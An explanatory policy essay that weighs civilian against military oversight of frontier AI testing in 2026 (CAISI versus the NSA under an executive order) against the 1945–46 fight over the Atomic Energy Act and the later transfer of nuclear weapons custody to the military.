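# Civilian or military control of frontier AI oversight, and the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

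## The question, the agencies, and what "civilian control" means

The United States government tests some of the most capable AI models before their developers release them. Which part of the government should do this became openly disputed in June 2026. The two main candidates are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency inside the Department of Defense. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models can hack well enough to need special handling. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its own plan the same week. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the company wanted civilian agencies to oversee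 the safety of such models, with CAISI evaluating them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Oversight of frontier models means testing them, judging their risks, and, where the overseer has the power, delaying or restricting them on that basis. A pre-deployment evaluation is an outside body's test of a model before its release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to.

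The executive order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model," for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified process. A model with the most advanced biology capabilities in the world could still fall outside this definition.

Testing a model and acting on the results are separate jobs. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order creates no compulsory license or clearance. OpenAI's plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), would make CAISI the government's primary institution for frontier safety. Evaluation of the most capable models would be mandatory, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments",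 as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. So a person can favor a civilian tester and still leave the decision on how to act on the results to the president, the Pentagon or the company.

In practice the two jobs are already separate. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, days before the Commerce Department blocked it in June 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among people with access to the president. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

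### The bodies involved

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for standards and measurement. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, according to NIST (2024). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, saying in the Department of Commerce announcement that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, when Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The NIST page that lists its tasks is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of the argument over its future took place under the name CAISI.

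CAISI's listed tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its work is usually unclassified, but Edwards notes that its agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year federal loan.

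The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, but it also administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that in June 2026 the department used these controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Until then, the bureau's AI work had dealt mostly with chips. The department also has a unit that tests models, but that unit has no power over them.

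The NSA collects foreign communications and helps secure the government's classified and military networks. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, says the agency has one of the government's strongest groups of cyber specialists. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in cyberspace. The NSA's AI Security Center works with companies on protecting their models and, according to press reports that Horizon cites, with CAISI on evaluations. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency had taken a key role in the voluntary testing program, though its deputy director would not name the participating companies.

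The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, runs the armed forces. It is a dominant buyer of military technology and funds much research, so its interest in AI extends well beyond testing. Since September 2025, the executive branch has also called it the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats as a secondary designation.

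The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It defends most of the civilian government's networks and coordinates security guidance for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. CISA leads the work on the classified benchmark for covered frontier models together with the NSA and the Treasury, which is new to AI policy. Its capacity is in doubt. Horizon reported in June 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

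The Department of Energy is relevant because its 17 national laboratories operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and employ scientists in almost every field. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department that develops, produces and maintains the country's warheads. They have classified facilities and long experience with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Horizon considers the national laboratories a plausible place for AI testing if CAISI's role in it shrinks.

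The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA and the CIA, and directs the collection of intelligence on foreign AI. He also leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Two White House offices are also involved. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, has a staff of a few dozen and coordinates cyber policy across the government. It reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409.

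### Four meanings of civilian control

People who call for civilian control of AI oversight may mean civilian command, civilian administration, civilian custody, or independence from the president. A body can meet one of these criteria but not another.

Civilian command means that elected and appointed civilians direct the armed forces. The NSA is under civilian command because its director, General Rudd, answers to the secretary of defense, a civilian, who answers to the president. If civilian control means only this, the United States already has it, and the executive order did not change that. But the order makes the NSA director personally responsible for designating covered frontier models, after he consults several civilian officials and the rest of his department. A general therefore makes the decision, though civilians can overrule him. This will satisfy critics who care about who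 has the final say, but it may not satisfy those who care about who examines the evidence first.

Civilian administration means that an agency outside defense and intelligence runs a technology or its oversight. CAISI, CISA and the Treasury qualify, but the NSA does not, whoever commands it. The NNSA is harder to classify. It formally qualifies as a civilian agency in a civilian department, but its main product is warheads for the armed forces. If Congress moved AI testing to the NNSA's weapons laboratories, that would satisfy people whose concern is keeping the work out of the Pentagon, but it would do little for those who want testers with no stake in weapons and no habit of secrecy.

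The Director of National Intelligence is hard to classify for a different reason. Clayton is a civilian, as are the vice president and the Treasury secretary, who serve on his Super Intelligence Force, but his office exists to lead the spy agencies. Oversight under Clayton is civilian if the word describes the person in charge, but not in the administrative sense, where it describes the agency and its work.

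Civilian custody is physical possession of the dangerous thing by a civilian agency. This meaning comes from the atomic debate, which concerned bombs and fissile material that had to be kept in guarded buildings. A frontier model is a file of numerical parameters, called weights, held by the company that trained it. No civilian agency has custody of frontier models in this sense, and under the executive order the government asks only for access. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, named after the NSA's deputy director, the NSA might use a service on the company's own computers or run the model in an environment that the government controls. In the second case, a defense agency would possess a working copy and the company would keep its own. Custody would mean very little for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the White House has left them out of the testing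 program. Demanding civilian custody of AI would thus mean demanding that the government take model weights from private firms, which is a much larger step than moving a testing job from one agency to another.

Independence means that the law protects an agency's leaders and findings from day-to-day direction by the president. A White House office can be under civilian control in the other senses without being independent. The staff of the National Cyber Director, for example, work under civilian command and outside the defense and intelligence agencies, but their purpose is to carry out the president's policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account in The Information that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former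 officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

CAISI already had little independence. No law sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer points out, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days in the job. In June administration officials, including Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. CAISI remained a civilian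 agency throughout. The other bodies described above are no more independent in this sense, because the president can dismiss the head of each one.

That episode also weakens the common assumption that a civilian tester will be open, because civilians gave the instruction to stop sharing findings and a civilian agency obeyed it. The Journal's report connects CAISI's earlier freedom to share findings with its civilian status. Analysts in the report expected less publication if security agencies gained control, and they may well be right about the tendency.

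People who object to the NSA's role can therefore want quite different things, such as a lighter process or a more open one. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* includes a comment from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who welcomed OpenAI's plan because he thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from turning into a licensing regime. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency in the Defense Department will judge models by classified criteria. She notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and offers the public no way to obtain the criteria or the results. She contrasts this with fields such as drug approval, in which the government evaluates products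 for public safety. Her complaint concerns disclosure, and she may not want a drug-style veto over AI. Still, a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, which is the sort of power Ball hopes a civilian tester will never acquire.

Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State because they see a possible conflict between the Commerce Department's economic mission and safety. They would accept a less civilian agency in exchange for more distance from business. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that review before release is reasonable and asks for published thresholds, fixed timelines and accountability. Her standards do little to settle which agency should do the work, and Congress could impose them on the NSA as easily as on NIST.

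People cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the precedent for this choice. A year after the Second World War, Congress placed a new and frightening technology, which the army had developed, under what the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) describes as a non-military commission with sole control over atomic energy. The Act followed a long fight over a rival bill that would have let military officers serve on the governing body. The parallel with CAISI and the NSA is easy to see, and Gibbons (2026) observes with some unease in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were already widespread in policy debate. Some papers cite the Act for reasons other than military control. *Who should hold the keys?* (Berger, 2026) uses it as an example of federal control over private builders, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats it as an administrative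 precedent for classifying AI research.

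## The fight over the May–Johnson and McMahon bills, 1945–46

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the US Army controlled nearly all atomic energy work in the country. Major General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. The project had production plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and a research laboratory in Chicago. Hardly anyone thought this arrangement should last. Groves, the senior science administrators and the scientists who later fought them all expected Congress to hand the work to a permanent commission. They disagreed about who could serve on it, whom it should answer to, and how much it should keep secret.

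### The War Department's bill

The War Department began drafting atomic energy legislation before the United States dropped the first atomic bomb. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Harry Truman on the bomb and postwar policy. Two of its members, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, were leaders of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for wartime research. The drafting started from that agency's plans. According to EBSCO, two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, then made important changes to them.

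The draft already worried some of the people behind it. According to the notes of an Interim Committee meeting, Conant was concerned about the commission's "sweeping powers" over research. He wanted a quantitative limit below which university laboratories could use the material for basic research with considerable freedom. The physicist Karl Compton suggested defining the limit by the amount of energy released, and the committee agreed that the bill should require the commission to set such a limit. Groves, whom scientists later accused of wanting to keep atomic energy for the army, said at the same meeting that some commissioners should have military experience but that they need not represent the army or navy.

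Truman sent Congress a message on October 3, 1945, urging quick action. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the May–Johnson bill. Accounts differ on whether federal agencies had approved it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had, while Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* says that the affected agencies had.

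The May–Johnson bill would have created a commission of nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator to run the program. Military officers could serve on the commission. The two administrators were meant to be civilians, but according to the National WWII Museum, the president could appoint officers if he declared a threat to security. This exception mattered more because part-time commissioners would have depended heavily on the administrator.

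May gave the bill one day of public hearings, on October 9. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favor, arguing that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Bush added that suitable domestic legislation was necessary because every nation would try to catch up with the United States in so powerful a field.

Three of the project's best-known physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, also accepted the bill at first, Oppenheimer with some misgivings. They had sat on the Interim Committee's scientific panel and knew the people behind the draft. Oppenheimer gave weight to Bush and Conant's work on it. All three wanted Congress to act quickly because the laboratories were running on wartime authority and had no settled future. They also thought a commission in charge of a field nobody yet understood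 would need wide discretion. Their reasons for passing a law soon and trusting the people who would first apply it had little to do with whether officers should hold the top posts, which is probably why they could support a bill that many of their colleagues saw as a military takeover.

### The scientists' revolt

The opposition was strongest at the Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, traces it partly to the war. Researchers had chafed under the army's secrecy rules and under Groves, whom many considered an anti-intellectual authoritarian. In an April memorandum, the physicist James Franck warned that secrecy would become intolerable if it brought scientists' consciences into conflict with their oaths. The army had also gathered the country's physicists at a few sites, creating the network they now used to oppose its bill. Chicago sent telegrams to Los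 Alamos, and researchers at Oak Ridge telephoned colleagues in New York.

The scientists' main complaint was that the bill would extend wartime control of research into peacetime. They could accept such control during a war, but now they wanted to exchange results freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for security breaches, which Atomic Archive gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. (Garisto gives the same prison term but a $10,000 fine, and the National WWII Museum gives five years and a $100,000 fine.) Time reported that the emphasis on secrecy seemed to them to reflect an army view of the atom as primarily a weapon.

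May's decision to hold a single day of hearings turned these complaints into a campaign. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, who had all worked on the project, protested, and Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress. Los Alamos was divided, because many there were loyal to Oppenheimer. Willy Higinbotham, a physicist at the laboratory, wrote to the Chicago group on October 16 that there was still "no unanimity of opinion" about the bill. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week.

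The scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. Their supporters organized an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation, joined the campaign. Garisto says the campaign made three arguments: control should be civilian, secrecy would damage science, and atomic weapons needed international control. The last two arguments would have applied even to a secretive national commission with no military officers.

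May gave way and added a hearing on October 18. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, testified that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also presented a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations. They objected that the bill required the commission to promote science and the general welfare but provided no means of enforcing this, and that neither the commission nor its administrator answered to the president or anyone else. They added that the commission could use its own security rules to hide its actions and would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", as quoted by the National WWII Museum.

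That last objection does not fit well with the usual story of civilians against soldiers. The petitioners thought the May–Johnson commission would be too independent of an elected president. They could have objected to an all-civilian commission with the same legal position for the same reason.

The bill got out of May's committee, but the full House never voted on it. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed it with a parliamentary maneuver. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman an analysis of its faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

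The scientists deserve much of the credit for this. The historian Donald Strickland, quoted by Garisto, called theirs perhaps the only sustained political campaign by scientists as such in history. But Vandenberg's delay also helped by giving them time to organize, and Truman heard objections from his own staff as well as from physicists.

### McMahon's committee and its bill

Congress had a rival plan almost from the start. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported in September that Vandenberg had proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to study the atomic bomb. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had meanwhile introduced a bill to establish federal control and ban private exploitation. Vandenberg's joint committee was never formed, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to set up its own special committee, which he chaired.

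McMahon had to work with senators who were not his allies. The record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) for November 28 lists Vandenberg and Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the War Department's bill, as present. McMahon's influence came partly from the committee's staff, which included Condon, one of the rebel scientists, as scientific adviser and James Newman as special assistant. The senators spent several weeks learning the physics and hearing witnesses, including Groves, whereas May had tried in October to finish his public hearings in a day.

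On December 20 McMahon introduced his substitute for the May–Johnson bill. It proposed five full-time civilian commissioners whom the president could dismiss at will, which would make them easier for him to control than May–Johnson's. The government would own all fissionable material, meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and the commission would have custody of the weapons. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Oak Ridge weapons plant, quotes a clause under which "basic scientific information" in the field "may be freely disseminated". These terms answered most of the scientists' objections.

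Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists four objections Groves had to the bill. He thought its security provisions were weak, and the clause on free dissemination gave him some reason to think so. He also thought the bill gave the armed forces too little say, since they had no seat on the commission and, in this version, no committee attached to it.

He also wanted the commissioners to work part-time, because he expected more eminent people to agree to serve on those terms. The wartime record gave this some support, since Conant had remained president of Harvard while he helped direct the country's weapons research. But part-time commissioners would have left more of the work to the administrator, the arrangement that had made the May–Johnson bill so suspect.

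His remaining objection was to civilian custody of the weapons, because in an emergency the armed forces would have to get a bomb from another agency before they could use it. The other side worried about what officers might do with bombs they already held. This disagreement was harder to settle than the one over commissioners, since Congress could give the military a voice without a vote, but either civilians or the military had to hold the bombs.

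Truman sided with McMahon in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, dated February 1, 1946. He said that the commission should consist exclusively of full-time civilian members, who could include former military personnel, and that he preferred three members to five because larger bodies had proved unwieldy. He also called for a government monopoly on fissionable material, compulsory licensing of private patents on atomic devices, freedom for independent research, and a commission ready to carry out international agreements. Four months earlier, he had urged Congress to pass a bill that would have allowed military officers to run the program. He did not mention this change of mind, saying only that he could now make his recommendations "in greater detail than before".

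### The spy case and the Vandenberg amendment

Later that month Canada announced that it had detained people suspected of spying for the Soviet Union. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed the network when he defected the previous September. One of its sources, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had given Soviet agents information about atomic research he had worked on in Canada.

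The Nunn May case made the clause on free dissemination much harder to defend. It also helped those who wanted a larger military role, although it was poor evidence that civilians would guard secrets worse than soldiers had, since Nunn May had passed his while wartime security rules were in force. It was better evidence that the secrets were valuable and that other governments wanted them, which was enough to persuade many senators.

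The December bill had listed among its purposes the free dissemination of basic scientific information and "maximum liberality" with related technical information. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) replaced this purpose with "the control of scientific and technical information", in a form that would permit enough dissemination to encourage scientific progress. Y-12 attributes the change to growing suspicion of the Soviet Union during those months, and Garisto ties some of it directly to the spy case.

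In March, over McMahon's opposition, the special committee adopted an amendment from Vandenberg that attached a military board to the commission. The board could advise and consult with the commission on every matter the board considered relevant to the common defense and security. If it thought the commission was endangering either, it could appeal to the president.

The problem was that "common defense and security" could cover almost anything the commission did. In 1946 the country's only working use for atomic energy was in bombs, and even a civilian reactor would produce plutonium. The board would also decide what the phrase covered. Critics saw a body of officers that could examine all of the commission's business and take any disagreement to the White House. The five civilian commissioners would sign the orders knowing that the military could contest each one. The scientists' groups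 and their allies revived the autumn's campaign, and the committee received a large number of protest letters.

Vandenberg and the committee rewrote the amendment within a few weeks. The new version, which became law, set up the Military Liaison Committee. Its members came from the War and Navy Departments, and the two secretaries decided how many. The main change was to narrow the amendment's subject from defense and security in general to "military applications" of atomic energy. Congress gave examples: all work on bombs, from design to storage and use; the share of fissionable material that military researchers would get; and the handling of information about how to make or use the weapons.

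Within that field, the commission had to consult the committee and keep it fully informed, and the committee had to tell the commission about the atomic work of the War and Navy Departments. The committee could make written recommendations at any time. If it concluded that something the commission had done, planned or failed to do conflicted with either department's responsibilities, it could refer the matter to the two secretaries. If either secretary agreed, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final.

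The committee could not vote on the commission's decisions or veto them, and the clause did not require the commission to wait during an appeal. An officer who wanted to overturn a decision also had to convince a civilian secretary before the dispute could reach the president. As in the first version, however, the committee judged for itself which matters had a military application. The protest had considerably narrowed the military's access, but the armed forces still had a legal right to see and contest the work they cared about most.

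The special committee now had a bill to send to the Senate. Time reported that the committee had debated for more than five months, with a last heated argument over whether the commissioners should be civilian or military. McMahon (1946) presented the bill on April 19 in a 125-page report, *Atomic energy act of 1946*. The bill also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress.

### The House, the conference and the final Act

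The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1. It met more resistance in the House, where the Military Affairs Committee, still chaired by May, had jurisdiction. The bill reached the floor only in mid-July, and the *Congressional Record* (1946) shows it before the House on July 17. The House passed an amended version on July 20 by 265 votes to 79.

The most important amendment would have put one military representative on the commission, giving the armed forces a vote of the kind the Senate had refused them. Time reported that in the conference between the two chambers, the senators held out for an all-civilian commission and the House backed down. Vandenberg, who had proposed the military board in March, led the senators. His position had been fairly consistent. He wanted the armed forces to have information and a right of appeal, but he was willing to leave the decisions to civilians.

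The conference also had to settle who could own inventions in atomic energy. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in favor of the Senate's restrictive patent rules, according to Byron Miller, a participant quoted in Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*. Millikin argued that only those rules would both protect secrecy and serve the taxpayers who had paid for the technology. The conference dropped most of the House's substantive amendments. Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the army on January 1, 1947.

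The table compares the War Department's bill, McMahon's original bill and the law.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | First McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine | Five | Five |
| Full or part time | Part time, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full time | Full time |
| Could officers serve? | Yes | Not while on active duty | Not while on active duty, except as head of the Division of Military Application |
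| Removal by the president | Critics said the commission did not answer to him | At his pleasure | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Custody of weapons | Commission to hold materials, plants and information; no rule for civilian custody of finished bombs | Commission | Commission, unless the president directed delivery to the armed forces |
| Military role | Officers eligible for the top posts | No military committee attached | Military Liaison Committee, with rights to information, consultation and appeal |
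| Penalties for security breaches | Up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, in most accounts | Basic scientific information free to circulate; the heaviest penalties came later | Up to 20 years and a $20,000 fine; death or life imprisonment for intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it |

The Act kept serving officers off the AEC indirectly, by barring its members from any other employment rather than by requiring them to be civilians. The 1870 statute to which Truman's letter alluded also applied, and under it an army officer who took a civil office lost his commission. Congress waived that rule only for the director of the Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces and could keep his rank while he served. Former officers could still become commissioners, and one of the first five, Lewis Strauss, had been a rear admiral in the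 navy.

A general manager appointed by the president carried out the commissioners' administrative work. Four divisions handled research, production, engineering and military application. The president also chose a General Advisory Committee of nine people "from civilian life" to advise on scientific and technical questions, which gave the scientists their own formal channel. The committee had no right of appeal like the one Congress gave the officers.

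The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country and, apart from small research facilities, all the plants that could produce it. The commission could make atomic weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The president could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or to let them make weapons themselves.

### What the dispute was about

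In the familiar account, Congress had to choose between military and civilian control, and scientists persuaded it to choose civilian control. Atomic Archive describes the outcome as a victory for supporters of civilian authority over those who wanted continued military stewardship. The historian Stephanie Hinnershitz, writing for the National WWII Museum, is more critical of the May–Johnson bill and describes some of its provisions as apparent back doors to continued military influence. She thinks the scientists succeeded in their broader mission, and counts looser restrictions on sharing knowledge among their gains.

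The May–Johnson bill also provided for a commission that was civilian in form. It allowed military officers to serve but did not require any. Two civilians, Bush and Conant, designed much of the bill, and the president would still have commanded the armed forces. Both bills therefore provided for civilian control if the term meant only civilian command.

Both sides also agreed on the need for a government monopoly. Bush, Conant and Groves told the House that only government control could prevent misuse, and Truman wrote much the same to McMahon about fissionable material. Much of the quarrel was about secrecy and the freedom of research, where the scientists did less well than the familiar version suggests. The May–Johnson bill, which they had denounced, threatened them with up to ten years in prison, but the law that replaced it allowed the death penalty. The new law's fines were lower and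 its gravest penalty required proof of intent to injure the United States, but it's hard to call it more lenient. Even someone who disclosed secrets with only "reason to believe" that they would be used against the country still faced up to ten years.

The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that the historian Alex Wellerstein began, says that the Act's overall framework very much embodied civilian control, since a civilian agency would manage both military and peaceful development. But it also says that last-minute changes, including heavy punishments for spreading secrets, defeated some of the scientists' goals. This seems the better reading, because the scientists won civilian control of atomic energy but lost much of what they had hoped civilians would do with it.

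The military question was more than a slogan. Under the May–Johnson bill, a president could have chosen a part-time board with a general running the program. As late as July 1946, a majority in the House wanted an officer on the commission. Groves plainly cared who held the weapons. The two sides wanted incompatible things on that point, and McMahon's side prevailed in the text of the law.

The public argument was mostly about generals, but the bills also differed on how independent the commission would be from the president. The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners thought the May–Johnson commission would answer to nobody. McMahon's first bill let the president dismiss commissioners at will. The final Act took a middle position, with fixed terms and removal only for stated causes, although the first commissioners' terms would all expire after two years.

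Some of the main histories also come from people with a stake in the outcome. *A Law Is Passed* (Miller, 1948) is an early account by one of the people most responsible for writing the legislation. Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962) is the AEC's official history. They could use classified files, but AEC officials could change what they wrote, and *The President and the Bomb* advises readers to treat the book as a first draft. Its account of motives calls for particular caution, because an agency founded in the name of civilian control had an interest in how people remembered the alternative.

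The bill left much about custody of the bombs undecided. The AEC would hold them at first, but the president could order it to hand over as many as he thought national defense required. Congress set no limit on the number and did not require him to ask for them back.

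## How far civilian control held after 1946

The Atomic Energy Commission opened on January 1, 1947, with about 4,000 civilian employees, 2,000 military personnel and 38,000 people working for its contractors, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. It owned the laboratories, the plants and the bombs. In April its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that there were about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams ready to assemble them. He gave the number aloud because the written report left it blank. This account comes from *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), which records how the Department of Defense came to hold the weapons.

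Twenty years later the armed forces held all the country's atomic weapons.

### Custody of the weapons

The military began asking for the bombs back almost as soon as it lost them. It still had a role in the program through the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which trained officers and enlisted men under General Groves to handle atomic weapons. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Lilienthal answered that only the president could change the arrangement.

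The argument over custody of the bombs was partly technical. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that skilled civilians who inspected them would also find ways to improve them. The officers replied that men who would have to use a weapon in battle needed to handle, assemble and repair it first. They had a point, since secrecy rules kept most of them from even looking at a bomb casing. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds two other motives in Lilienthal's journals. Lilienthal thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb, and he wanted to establish his agency's territory early.

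The two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, argued that a single chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight, and that it should include control of their weapons. Donald Carpenter, the new civilian chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, proposed that the military take custody and give the commission access for research. Lilienthal refused. On June 24, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

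Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman for custody of the stockpile on July 21. Truman refused, and three days later declared publicly that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal, he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation. Forrestal also recalled Truman saying that he might reconsider after the fall elections, so the refusal was less absolute than the public statement suggested.

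Even while civilian control held, the commission depended heavily on soldiers. By 1950, one permanent storage site, known as Baker, had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel. The military staff handled inspection, maintenance and guarding under the commission's supervision, and the commission had no plan for running the sites without them. It did keep the authority to release a weapon, which mattered a good deal as long as the president wanted a civilian agency to have it.

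Custody of the early bombs could be handed over to the military in parts. The nuclear core could be stored separately from the casing and explosives, and a bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion. In June 1950 Truman permanently transferred 90 non-nuclear assemblies to the armed forces for training. That summer, as the Korean War began, he let the military store others in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The cores remained in the United States and would be flown out if he ordered an attack.

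The first cores went to the military on April 6, 1951. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, had somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for them and called the White House, but Truman had already decided to agree. The weapons reached Guam in late June, in the charge of the air force's chief of staff as the president's personal representative. According to a commission paper, Dean regarded this as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. The paper was attached to Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide sent to President John Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961. At least one commissioner was less troubled, and thought the commission's custody was already "an empty concept".

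The Joint Chiefs reopened the general question of custody in December 1951. They thought divided responsibility for the stockpile was harmful and wanted enough weapons in military hands to be ready for war. In a letter the following May, Dean (1952) asked for changes to their paper so that nobody would read it as limiting the National Security Council's role in advising the president on the use of atomic weapons. Truman decided that September that the Department of Defense would have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many at home as "operational flexibility" required. The commission would keep the rest, and the president alone would authorize use.

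The phrase "operational flexibility" set no real limit on the military's share. Early in Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, the acting secretaries of state and defense agreed to recommend transferring all completed weapons to the military, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953). Eisenhower approved a smaller step in June 1953, releasing enough cores to match the non-nuclear parts that the forces already had at sea and in overseas territory under full American control. In December 1954 he approved a much larger dispersal to bases at home and abroad.

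In August 1955, Eisenhower ordered that weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, stay in the Atomic Energy Commission's custody even when the military stored them at its own bases. This required civilian custodians at bomber bases and on warships. The military complained that the custodians slowed its preparations, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson warned that a civilian aboard a ship, even well disguised, might reveal what it was carrying. The commission gave way. By early 1957 it was relying on military officers at all these sites, including the commanders of the bases and ships, to hold the weapons as its designated representatives, so the weapons still counted as being in civilian custody.

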